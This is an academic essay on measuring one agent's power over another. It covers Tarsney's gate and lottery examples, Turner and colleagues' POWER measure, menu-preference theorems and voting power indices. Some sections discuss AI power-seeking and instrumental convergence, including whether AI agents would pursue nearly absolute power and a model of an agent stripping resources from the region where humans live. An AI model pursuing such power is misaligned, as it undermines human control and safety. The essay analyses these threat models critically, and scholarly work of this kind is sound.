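In the triangle of lotteries, the lotteries reachable under Strike are those in which no outcome has a probability above 1/2. Under Raise, they are those in which no outcome has a probability below 1/5. The two regions are triangles with the same centre that point in opposite directions. The corners of each lie outside the other, so ordinary inclusion can't rank them. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change either region, so permuted inclusion can't rank them either.

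Tarsney explains the result by saying that agents can want different kinds of power that are hard to compare. An agent he calls "easy to please" finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best, and mainly wants protection against the few bad ones. A "hard to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst, and mainly wants to make the few good ones more likely. For example, someone who enjoys almost any food but is allergic to shellfish wants a veto over the group's choice of restaurant. A collector who cares about a single painting wants a better chance of winning it at auction, and has no use for a veto over other lots.

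The same problem arises with other differences between agents. If most of an agent's utilities lie close together and a few are far above or below, it wants to influence the probabilities of those few outcomes. If its utilities cluster near 0 and near 1, it mainly wants to reach the upper cluster and cares little which outcome it gets there. Symmetry doesn't determine which kind of agent is more common, because it requires each outcome to have the same chance of being the favourite but doesn't limit how far the second choice falls behind the first.

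### Averaging over events

Tarsney considers one natural way to give every subtree a number. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "*x* or *y*". For each event, we find the highest probability the agent can give it with any strategy, and the subtree's number is the average of these probabilities over all events. With three outcomes there are eight events, including the empty one, which never happens, and the one containing all three outcomes, which always happens. In the gate example, B's figures are as follows.

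| Event | Open | Narrow | Shut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| *y* | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| *z* | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| *x* or *y* | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| *x* or *z* | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| *y* or *z* | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| *x*, *y* or *z* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

This ranking is complete, because we can always compare two numbers. It is also a goal-independent measure, meaning its value doesn't depend on B's actual final goals. It puts Narrow above Shut, which agrees with what most random agents would choose.

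But by Proposition 5, the measure must fail somewhere, and it fails when comparing Strike and Raise. Under Strike, the agent can give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1, so the average is 11/16 (about 0.69). Under Raise, the probabilities are 3/5 and 4/5, so the average is 13/20 (0.65). The measure ranks Strike higher, although nearly everyone in a population of hard-to-please agents would pick Raise.

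The average depends on assumptions about goals. Maximising an event's probability is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is 1 for each outcome in the event and 0 for the rest. So the event average is the average success of eight imaginary agents. Three of them want a single outcome, three want to avoid a single outcome, and two don't care what happens. The three that want to avoid an outcome each gain 1/5 from having Strike instead of Raise, and the three that want a single outcome each lose 1/10. Strike therefore has the higher average, even though the six agents with preferences split evenly between the two subtrees. If we averaged over single outcomes only, Raise would have the higher average, 3/5 to 1/2.

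None of the eight imaginary agents has an outcome it ranks between its best and worst. As a result, the event average can wrongly tie two subtrees even when inclusion ranks one above the other. Suppose one subtree lets the agent assign the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the three outcomes in any of the six possible orders. Another allows only the order (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and its two rotations. In both subtrees, the agent can give any single outcome a probability of at most 1/2 and any two outcomes a combined probability of at most 5/6, so both have an event average of 5/8. But half of all agents with three different utilities strictly prefer the larger subtree, because only it lets them give their best outcome the highest probability and their worst the lowest. The other half are indifferent.

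### Which requirement to drop

No measure of power can rank every pair, predict what random agents choose, and assume nothing about their goals beyond Tarsney's three conditions. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power based on first principles alone will be either incomplete or unable to predict those choices.

If a ranking doesn't have to be complete, we can work out exactly which pairs it may cover. Any three utilities can be assigned to *x*, *y* and *z* in six ways, which are equally likely by symmetry. If, for every three utilities, at least as many of these assignments favour subtree *s* as favour *t*, then a random agent is at least as likely to choose *s* as *t* under every permitted distribution. If, for some three utilities, more assignments favour *t*, then a population made up almost entirely of agents with those utilities will mostly pick *t*, so we can't rank *s* at least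 as high as *t*. According to Thorstad, Turner and colleagues use a related count of relabellings to define what "most" reward functions favour.

Narrow passes this count against Shut because it wins in at least the four assignments in which *z* isn't the favourite. Strike and Raise are the worst possible case, because all six assignments favour Strike when *m* is above 1/3 and Raise when it is below. The count's ranking covers more pairs than any of the four relations, but, as with permuted inclusion, its judgements of equal power aren't transitive.

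We could instead give up ignorance and specify how utilities are distributed. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the middle utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two, so a random agent picks Strike with probability 2/3. Weaker assumptions can also rank this pair. Gallow assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent and that each has a distribution symmetric about the same mean. Reflecting all of an agent's utilities about that mean turns 1, *m* and 0 into 1, 1 − *m* and 0, so *m* is as likely to be above 2/3 as below 1/3. Easy-to-please agents are then as common as hard-to-please ones, and a random agent is at least as likely to choose Strike as Raise. Gallow's assumptions don't determine whether utilities cluster in the middle or near the extremes, and the ranking of other pairs depends on that.

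Even if we know the whole distribution, there may be no number that predicts every choice between two subtrees. Take the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and its rotations (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), and suppose nearly every agent wants just one outcome.

| Lottery | Chance of success if the agent wants *x* | If it wants *y* | If it wants *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
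| (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

About two thirds of these agents prefer the second lottery to the first, two thirds prefer the third to the second, and two thirds prefer the first to the third. Any measure that assigns numbers must rank the three or treat some as equal, so it will contradict the majority on at least one pair. Majority votes between three candidates can produce the same kind of cycle. Measures that average over goals fix a distribution and use it to calculate an average value for each subtree, but the subtree with the higher average isn't always the one more agents would choose.

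The remaining option is to give up prediction. We could keep the event average, for example, as a description of how much an agent can influence, and accept that some populations will prefer the subtree with the lower score. But we would then need some other reason to prefer one set of weights to another. If A moves B from Strike to Raise, B loses power by the event average but gains power by the average over single outcomes. Only the event average gives weight to B's ability to avoid outcomes. It seems hard to choose between the two averages without some view about which kind of power matters, and that is close to a view about what B might want.

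### Absolute and nearly absolute power

Incompleteness matters least when one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Open gives B absolute power. B can then reach every lottery, so no other subtree can be better for an agent, whatever its goals. Inclusion and permuted inclusion rank absolute power above every subtree with a smaller reachable set, including Strike and Raise.

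Interiority and its permuted form rank absolute power above a subtree only if every outcome in that subtree keeps a positive probability whatever the agent does. This is true of Raise but not of Strike, where the agent can rule out an outcome. An agent content with two of the three outcomes already gets everything it wants from Strike, so it would gain nothing from absolute power.

Such an agent also won't take risks for it. Suppose B has Strike and can gamble for Open, but gets its worst outcome if the gamble fails. Open is worth 1 to B and failure is worth 0, so B accepts only if the probability of success is above (1 + *m*)/2. If B wants a single outcome, it accepts anything better than even odds, but if it is content with either of two outcomes, it refuses any gamble that could fail.

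Tarsney accepts that absolute power is an idealisation. It may even be impossible, if we describe outcomes in fine enough detail or if rational agents should never be certain of anything empirical. But he argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because both the expected utility of a subtree and the probability that a random agent chooses it vary continuously with the set of reachable lotteries.

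The claim about expected utility is correct, but the claim about the probability of choice can fail where agents are exactly indifferent. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a random agent picks Open over Narrow with probability 2/3, counting half of those who are indifferent. Suppose Open is then weakened slightly, so that B can give any outcome a probability of 0.98 but the other two keep 0.01 each. Every B whose favourite is *x* or *y* now strictly prefers Narrow, which still offers that favourite for certain. The probability of picking the weakened version of Open is therefore just under 1/3, so a small imperfection has reversed the majority. The choice makes little difference to these agents, since the weakened version still gives everyone at least 98% of the utility of their favourite outcome.

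Every B that has any preferences does still prefer nearly absolute power to an option that leaves it with little influence, such as Shut. Tarsney's conclusion about AI is therefore conditional. If future artificial agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, most of them will find it tempting, unless they can expect very good results without it or seeking it has very serious drawbacks. If they instead live among many powerful agents, as humans do now, seeking power carries serious risks and closes off options such as a quiet private life. In that case, we may be able to predict relatively little about what they will do from the general usefulness of power.

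### Whether agents pursue what would help them

So far, the test of a ranking has been whether it predicts choice. Thorstad questions how much such predictions tell us. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that some things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals, across many goals and situations (Goal Realization), from the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things (Goal Pursuit). He had already drawn this distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and Gallow makes essentially the same one.

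Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that pursuing something is different from pursuing it regardless of the consequences, and that arguments for catastrophe from AI only work if agents would seek power to an extreme degree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may still give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere, and so may not try to destroy its competitors.

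Goal Realization isn't entirely straightforward either. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. In Tarsney's framework, it means increasing expected utility. A hard-to-please agent wants only one outcome, and Raise increases its chance of getting that outcome from 1/2 to 3/5. An agent with utilities 1, *m* and 0 may have no single chance of success to increase, only an expected utility.

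In Tarsney's test, agents choose between only two subtrees, and everything they care about is already in the outcomes, so the test doesn't concern pursuit. If the outcomes record whether the agent committed a robbery, inclusion doesn't rank robbing the bank above staying at home, so Thorstad's refusal is not a counterexample to Proposition 1.

Adding a third option can also reveal differences that comparing acts two at a time would miss. Gallow considers a "grand world" decision, where the outcomes record which act the agent chose, and assumes that the agent's utilities for all outcomes are independent and have the same normal distribution. An agent is then equally likely to prefer either act in any pair. But in his example with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The expected utility of an act with more predictable results varies more from one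 possible set of goals to another, so that act is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst.

Thorstad also doubts that random goals tell us much about real agents. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her. Symmetry makes the two people equally likely, but nobody who knew anything about the first person's upbringing or character would think they could easily have turned out like the second. Thorstad makes the same point about artificial agents that can learn values from reasonably good training. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems are close to random, so the two disagree less than it may seem. Tarsney also allows that an agent might have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. But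 he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so agents might still choose the option that gives them more power more often than not.

This distinction matters for measuring A's power over B. If a ranking passes Tarsney's test, the higher subtree is useful to B across many possible goals, but B may not resist losing it. And if we only predict what B will do, we can miss a loss of power, as when A plays Narrow against a B that likes *x* best.

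## Averaging over the goals an agent might have

As Strike and Raise showed, we can't completely rank subtrees in a way that predicts choices without assuming something about the agent's goals. The most direct assumption is a probability distribution over utility functions. We can then calculate how well the agent could do under each utility function and average the results, which gives every reachable set a number. Economists derived the same formula by studying people who don't yet know what they will want.

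### Choosing a menu before knowing what to order

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considers someone who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. For example, a diner might book a restaurant for next week without knowing what they will feel like eating. There are finitely many dishes, and a menu is any non-empty set of them. Kreps imposes three axioms on the diner's preferences between menus.

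- The diner can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive.
- The diner never prefers a menu to a longer one that includes all of its dishes.
- If adding certain dishes to a menu makes it no better, then adding them to a longer version of that menu makes the longer version no better either.

In symbols, the last axiom requires that if the diner is indifferent between *M* and *M* ∪ *N*, then the diner is also indifferent between *M* ∪ *K* and *M* ∪ *K* ∪ *N*, for every *K*. This is plausible because the diner orders only one dish. It would fail for a shopper who could take several things at once, since a right shoe is useless alone but useful with the left one.

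Kreps proves that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a finite list of possible tastes, with a value *u*ₛ(*d*) for each dish *d* under each taste *s*, such that the diner ranks menus by

*V*(*M*) = Σₛ max {*u*ₛ(*d*) : *d* in *M*}.

The diner acts as if they will discover their taste before ordering and then order the best dish available. The theorem derives these tastes from the diner's choices between menus, although many different lists of tastes can produce the same choices. If there is one taste for each dish, and it assigns 1 to that dish and 0 to every other, *V*(*M*) is the number of dishes on the menu.

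Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extend this to menus of lotteries in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001). A reachable set is a menu of lotteries, so their theorem applies directly to subtrees. They keep the first two axioms, require a strict preference between at least two menus, and add continuity and independence. Continuity requires that very small changes to two menus do not reverse a strict preference between them. If a tree starts with a chance node that leads to subtree *s* with probability α and to subtree *r* otherwise, its reachable set is a mixture of L(*s*) and L(*r*). Independence requires that if *s* ranks above *t*, this tree ranks above the same tree with *t* in place of *s*.

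A ranking with all these properties must have the form

*V*(*M*) = E[max {*u*(*l*) : *l* in *M*}],

where E is an average over utility functions *u* with non-negative weights. (If we drop the axiom that longer menus are never worse, some weights can be negative. A dieter who avoids restaurants with a dessert trolley has preferences of this kind.) So anyone who wants a complete, continuous ranking of subtrees that respects inclusion and independence is averaging over goals, perhaps without realising it. The event average from the last section is an example, with equal weights on eight utility functions.

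Under the theorem, choices between menus reveal which tastes the diner allows for, but not how likely the diner thinks each one is, because doubling all the utilities for one taste and halving its probability leaves the value of every menu unchanged. A weight therefore combines how likely a goal is with how much it matters. Separating the two requires a common scale for utilities across goals, and the same problem arises when comparing utilities between people.

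### POWER

Turner and colleagues apply this kind of average to Markov decision processes. Let *V*(*s*, *R*) be the greatest discounted sum of rewards the agent can collect from state *s* when its reward function is *R*. The average optimal value of *s* is the mean of *V*(*s*, *R*) over a distribution of reward functions. They found two faults with it as a measure of power. It includes *R*(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't affect. It also usually grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. They therefore define

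POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)].

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the first fault, and the factor in front removes the second. The discount weights on all later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and dividing by that total turns the sum of rewards into a weighted average reward per step.

The earlier example shows the effect. An agent on the right can settle in either of two states, an agent on the left can settle in only one, and an agent in the shutdown state has no choice. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

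| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 5.0 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | 5.8 | 58.3 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Right | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the agent becomes more patient, its options stay the same and its POWER hardly changes, but its average optimal value rises tenfold. On the right, the agent ends up with the better of two rewards, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. On the left, an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can be there only every other step, so its POWER is lower.

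POWER can't exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment. An agent reaches this maximum if it can get to any state in one step and then stay there, which is the counterpart of absolute power in Tarsney's trees. Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. So a step that a patient agent can immediately undo barely changes its POWER. If A shuts a door that B can open and close at will, B's POWER barely changes, but it may fall a lot if A also takes the key.

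POWER assumes that the agent will find the best policy for whatever goal it has, which can give odd results. There is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so in the second state it can expect a reward of only 1/2.

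A variant of POWER uses the best policy the agent knows about. Under this variant, A can reduce B's power by keeping B ignorant. For example, if B has access to a locked safe, B's POWER is the same whether or not B knows the combination, but the variant can differ between the two cases.

The action that leads to higher POWER may also not be the one most agents prefer. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The gate example gives nearly the same figures. With independent uniform utilities, B averages 0.7425 after the weakened version of Open from the last section and 2/3 after Narrow, although most agents prefer Narrow. Those agents would lose less than 0.02 if they got the weakened Open instead, while some of the others would gain almost 1.

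### Separating steering from luck

The same average gives B 3/4 after Open, 2/3 after Narrow and 1/2 after Shut. The 3/4 is the average of the largest of three draws, and the 2/3 is the average of the largest of two. After Shut, B gets an even lottery, so its expected utility is the mean of three draws, which averages 1/2.

Shut scores 1/2 although B controls nothing. The shutdown state in the table scores 1/2 for the same reason. POWER leaves out the reward an agent has already received, but it counts later rewards that the agent will receive whatever it does. The raw average therefore mixes luck with steering, which is the agent's ability to fit what happens to its goals.

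To isolate steering, we can subtract the average utility B would get if its choices didn't depend on its goal. Under this prior, that baseline is 1/2, because every outcome has an average utility of 1/2 and so does every fixed lottery over outcomes. Any average utility above 1/2 comes from B matching its choices to its goal.

| Subtree | Average best utility | Part due to steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
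| Open | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Narrow | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Strike | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Raise | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Shut | 0.500 | 0 |

The subtraction changes ratios but not differences. Playing Shut instead of Open reduces B's power by 1/4 on either measure, which is a third of B's power on the raw average and all of it on the corrected one.

If the prior treats outcomes differently, fixed lotteries don't all have the same average value, so we have to choose what to subtract. One natural choice is the highest average value B could get from a single lottery in the subtree, chosen before B learns its utilities. The steering part is then the value to B of learning its goals before it acts. This works badly when we already know B's goals. If B is certain to want only *x*, it gets 1 after Open and 1/3 after Shut, but steering is zero in both cases because B has nothing to learn. If we instead subtract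 the value of the even lottery everywhere, steering is 2/3 after Open and 0 after Shut. The second method seems better for measuring what A can do to B, though it needs a reference lottery that is independent of B's choices.

Subtraction also fails if another agent responds to B's goals. Suppose A has a fourth option, Serve, in which A finds out which outcome B likes best and brings it about. B again averages 3/4, which is 1/4 above the even lottery and the same as after Open, even though B never makes a choice. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, give the example of a benevolent master's slave, who may be well off without having any power. Average success measures B's power only if other agents' actions don't depend on B's goals.

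### How much depends on the prior

Under the uniform prior, Strike has a higher average than Raise, and most random agents prefer it. Other symmetric priors reverse the order of the averages. For example, if nearly every agent wants only one outcome, Raise averages close to 0.6 and Strike close to 0.5.

For any symmetric prior, Strike has the higher average exactly when the average gap between the worst and middle utilities is more than a third of the average gap between the worst and best. Under the uniform prior, the first gap is half the second, so Strike has the higher average. If we instead draw three independent uniform numbers and take the fourth power of each, so that most outcomes are nearly worthless and a few are good, the averages are 0.286 for Strike and 0.291 for Raise. With third powers, both are exactly 0.35. All these priors satisfy Tarsney's conditions and make the utilities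 of different outcomes independent, so these requirements do not settle which subtree offers more power.

The uniform prior also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A choice between *x* and *y* scores 2/3, and so does a choice between *x* and *z*. But suppose *z* is a trip to Amsterdam, and we count going by train and going by plane as separate outcomes with independent utilities. If the agent can choose how to travel, the second choice now has three outcomes and scores 3/4, even though only the description has changed. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, made a similar complaint in voting theory. Their opponents had modelled uncertainty by spreading outcomes uniformly over the possible states of the world, so their conclusions depended heavily on how they had divided up those states. Thorstad's Dreamland, which has many nearly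 identical states, relies on the same weakness.

Turner and colleagues accept that POWER depends on the prior. If the prior rewards only the shutdown state, that state even has the greatest possible POWER. They therefore take a prior together with every prior obtained from it by permuting the states, and count how many of these priors give each of two states more POWER than the other. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has more POWER under at least as many of these priors as the second does. When rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, permuting the states leaves the prior unchanged, so the first state has at least as much POWER under that prior itself.

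In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions what we can infer from this vote about an agent's behaviour. If the prior describes the agent's own uncertainty about its rewards, the agent maximises its expected reward given that uncertainty. It has no reason to consider permuted versions of its beliefs, so the vote has no bearing on what it does. If the vote instead describes how the agent could have turned out, it matters only if designers or environments could easily have produced the permuted rewards. Thorstad calls this assumption "designer neutrality" and says it needs an argument. We want to know what is likely given the choices that designers will actually make, and we can't learn this from a theorem that doesn't describe those choices.

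He raises the same objection to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their agent divides the universe into weighted regions and moves resources from low-weight regions to high-weight ones. It will strip resources from the region where humans live if that region's weight is low. But the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. They could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it.

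Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often designers will succeed, which can't be determined by averaging over hypothetical goals.

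Thorstad's objection is weaker when we want to measure what B could do. We don't have to believe that a tenant's goals were drawn at random to say that a landlord reduced the tenant's power by changing the locks. But we still need weights for the goals the tenant might have had, and if the weights aren't probabilities, they must reflect a judgement about which goals matter.

### Whether a measure of power may use preferences

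Voting theorists disagree about whether a measure of power should include preferences. The classical indices leave them out and measure how often a voter is decisive, meaning that changing that voter's vote would change the result. Under majority rule with three voters, a voter is decisive when the other two disagree. The Banzhaf index treats every vote as an independent coin toss, so each voter is decisive with probability 1/2. The Shapley-Shubik index corresponds to drawing one probability of a "yes" vote at random and using it for everyone. Voters then agree more often, and each is decisive with probability 1/3.

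In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis objected that power indices either ignore what the actors want or include it in unstable ways, and that they can't represent legislative procedure, such as who sets the agenda. In the same year, Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed the strategic power index, which starts from a sequential game. Each player has an ideal policy and wants the outcome as close to it as possible. We solve the game for its equilibrium for many combinations of ideal and initial policies, then average the distance between each player's ideal policy and the outcome.

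A player with no rights in the game will sometimes be close to the outcome by luck. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) explain in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* that the index therefore uses such a "dummy" player as its baseline. If Δᵢ is player *i*'s average distance from the outcome and Δ₀ is the dummy's, the normalised index is (Δ₀ − Δᵢ)/Δ₀. This is the same idea as subtracting 1/2 in the gate example.

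Suppose that policies are numbers between 0 and 1, that ideal policies are uniform over this range, and that one player dictates the policy. The dictator's average distance is 0. A dummy whose ideal is independent of the dictator's has an average distance of 1/3. So the dictator scores 1 and the dummy scores 0, as they should. But a player with no rights who always happens to agree with the dictator also scores 1. Another player with no rights, whose ideal is always 1 minus the dictator's, has an average distance of 1/2 and scores −1/2.

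Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén objected in 2004 that the index measures expected success, that averaging removes luck only under particular distributions, and that the index can become negative. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that a broad distribution of preferences and initial policies largely cancels out luck. This holds in the example if everyone's ideals are independent. But independence is again an assumption about preferences, and real players often have allies and opponents.

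Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject the whole approach. They define power as an ability to affect outcomes, and conclude that a measure of a player's power must not refer to that player's own preferences about affecting them. Someone may be able to do something they don't want to do, we don't normally mention desires when we describe abilities, and having an ability is different from using it. In their view, a player's power lies entirely in the strategies available under the game form, which is the rules of the game without anyone's preferences. An equilibrium can't measure players' power because it predicts how they will play.

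This is a strong argument against measuring power by how well a player's actual preferences are satisfied. Such a measure would miss B's loss when A plays Narrow and B likes *x* best. The argument is weaker against averages over many hypothetical goals, because they don't depend on what B actually wants. But they still depend on what B might want, and the case of Serve shows that they can count success as ability.

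Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that power has no single correct definition, and that we should choose one for its usefulness. They ask why anyone should care about an ability that it would be irrational to use. In their example, three legislators vote in turn on whether to raise their own salaries, and a majority decides. Each legislator gets 2 for voting against a raise that passes, 1 for voting for a raise that passes, 0 for voting against a raise that fails, and −1 for voting for a raise that fails.

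We can solve the game by working backward from the last vote. The last legislator supports the raise only if the other two have split. Knowing this, the second legislator votes the opposite way from the first. The first legislator can therefore vote against the raise and let the other two pass it. The payoffs are 2, 1 and 1. Indices based only on the voting rule give all three the same power, although each would prefer to vote first.

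The example shows that the order of voting matters, but it's less clear that the first legislator has more power over whether the raise passes. If one of the three opposed the raise and the others knew it, the raise would still pass, whichever legislator it was. The advantage of voting first is being able to leave the unpopular votes to colleagues. A payoff combines the policy and the blame in one number, so we can't tell from it which of the two a player influences.

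### Preferences as limits on what others can do

In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), Napel and Widgrén answer Braham and Holler differently. They agree that power concerns outcomes and not their utility, and they too consider the 1999 index's step from average utility to power problematic. But they argue that we need preferences to find out which outcomes a player can actually choose between. Those options depend on what the other players will do, which depends on what those players want and on what they expect the first player to do.

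The gate example supports them. Suppose A wants *x*, is indifferent between *y* and *z*, and knows B's preferences. If B likes *x* best, A can play Open. If B likes *z* best and *x* second, A plays Narrow, and B picks *x*. In every other case, A plays Shut, because both Open and Narrow would lead to an outcome A doesn't want. The rules let B choose *y* after Open or Narrow, but A plays neither when it expects B to choose *y*. So whatever B prefers, the result is either *x* or the even lottery. B's preferences affect its options, even though its strategies in the game form stay the same.

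Napel and Widgrén also deny any sharp line between physical constraints and constraints that come from preferences. Braham and Holler would count a phobia, but not an ordinary dislike, as a restriction on what someone can do. On that view, a claustrophobic person may lack the option of taking the lift, while someone who always takes the stairs for exercise still has it. Napel and Widgrén reply that strong dislike and phobia differ only in degree. They quote David Hume, who was not afraid of an enemy with a sword because he knew that fear of the magistrate would restrain the man as surely as iron chains.

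Napel and Widgrén also argue that measuring power requires more than saying whether someone has it. Both a mild medical isotope and plutonium can cause cancer, but plutonium is far more dangerous. To say how much power a player has, we must combine the situations in which that player could make a difference. Napel and Widgrén give more weight to the likelier situations and none to those that can't arise in equilibrium. Their measure is based on how sensitive the outcome is to a player's behaviour rather than how much the player likes the outcome, which removes the problem of the dictator's lucky ally. But the weights require assumptions about preferences, so the measure still depends on a prior.

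### Varying only one agent's preferences

Basteck and Lojkine's proposal keeps part of each view. They hold everyone else's preferences fixed, vary the agent's, and call the set of resulting outcomes the agent's "menu". The fixed preferences represent the real constraints that other people impose, as Napel and Widgrén require. The agent's actual preferences don't affect the menu, because it includes the outcomes of all the preferences the agent could have had. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter's menu has two outcomes if the voter is decisive and one otherwise. Its expected size is therefore 1 plus the probability of being decisive, and we can recover the classical indices from it.

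Their results apply to strategy-proof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The gate game isn't strategy-proof when A wants *x*. If B likes *y* best, B would gain by persuading A that B likes *z* best and *x* second, since A would then play Narrow and B could take *y*. Under a strategy-proof rule, each agent gets the best outcome on its menu, so a menu works much like a reachable set.

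Suppose that each outcome an agent cares about could be its unique favourite. Then the agent does at least as well under one strategy-proof rule as under another, whatever everyone's preferences, exactly when its menu under the first rule always includes its menu under the second. When neither menu includes the other, Basteck and Lojkine count the outcomes in each menu. If the agent's ranking of *m* outcomes is uniformly random, the agent gets its favourite from a menu of *k* outcomes with probability *k*/*m*. As with Kreps's diner, counting outcomes amounts to averaging over goals that each value a single outcome.

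They also distinguish an agent's influence over its own result, which they call freedom, from its influence over others' results, which they call power over others. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal own houses *a*, *b* and *c*. Under a rule called top trading cycles, each owner points to the owner of their favorite house, everyone in a closed circle trades, and the remaining owners repeat the process. From best to worst, Ben ranks the houses *a*, *c*, *b*, and Cal ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*.

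| House Ann likes best | Trades | House Cal gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Ann keeps *a*; Ben and Cal swap | *b* |
| *b* | Ann and Ben swap; Cal keeps *c* | *c* |
| *c* | Ann and Cal swap; Ben keeps *b* | *a* |

Ann's preferences determine which of the three houses Cal gets, although she may never think about Cal. Basteck and Lojkine's notion of power doesn't require Ann to use her influence as leverage or to overcome anyone's resistance.

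Under a serial dictatorship, in which people pick in a fixed order, one person can switch a later one between at most two objects. If Ann picks first and Ben second, Ben gets his second choice when Ann takes his favorite, and his first choice otherwise. The same limit holds for everyone further down the order. But people earlier in the order have more freedom to choose. Basteck and Lojkine prove that this trade-off is unavoidable with four or more people if the rule is efficient and no group can manipulate it. Such a rule can either give everyone a free choice of all objects for at least some preferences of the others, or limit each person's influence over any other to two objects, but not both.

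This approach to measuring A's power over B requires no assumptions about A's goals, but it does require assumptions about B's. If B likes *x* best, A can give B either *x* or the even lottery, so A's menu for B has two entries. If B likes *z* best and *x* second, Open leads to *z*, Narrow to *x* and Shut to the lottery, so the menu has three entries. When we don't know the other agents' preferences, Basteck and Lojkine suggest taking the expected size of the menu. If each outcome is equally likely to be B's sole favourite, the expected size is 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 7/3. This calculation again depends on a distribution over B's goals, and it gives an outcome B loves the same weight as one B can barely tolerate.

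## Counting attainable goals and measuring influence in bits

When neither of two menus includes the other, Basteck and Lojkine count the outcomes on each. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that counting, though it seems crude, is the only rule that satisfies three plausible axioms. Some later measures weight each goal by the agent's chance of attaining it, and others count distinguishable effects instead of goals. Both kinds are in bits, so a free choice among *k* things measures log₂ *k* bits.

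### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu compare sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. The comparisons are transitive and satisfy three axioms.

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

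Together, these axioms rank menus by their number of options. For example, {*b*} and {*d*} offer the same freedom, so adding *a* to both shows that {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *d*} do too. Likewise, {*a*} and {*c*} offer the same freedom, so adding *d* to both shows that {*a*, *d*} and {*c*, *d*} do too. Therefore {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} offer the same freedom. Repeating the argument shows that larger menus of equal size also rank equally, and the second and third axioms together imply that a menu with an extra option ranks higher.

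This measure does not depend on goals, so a menu with only your favourite dish counts as offering as much freedom as a menu with only a dish you hate.

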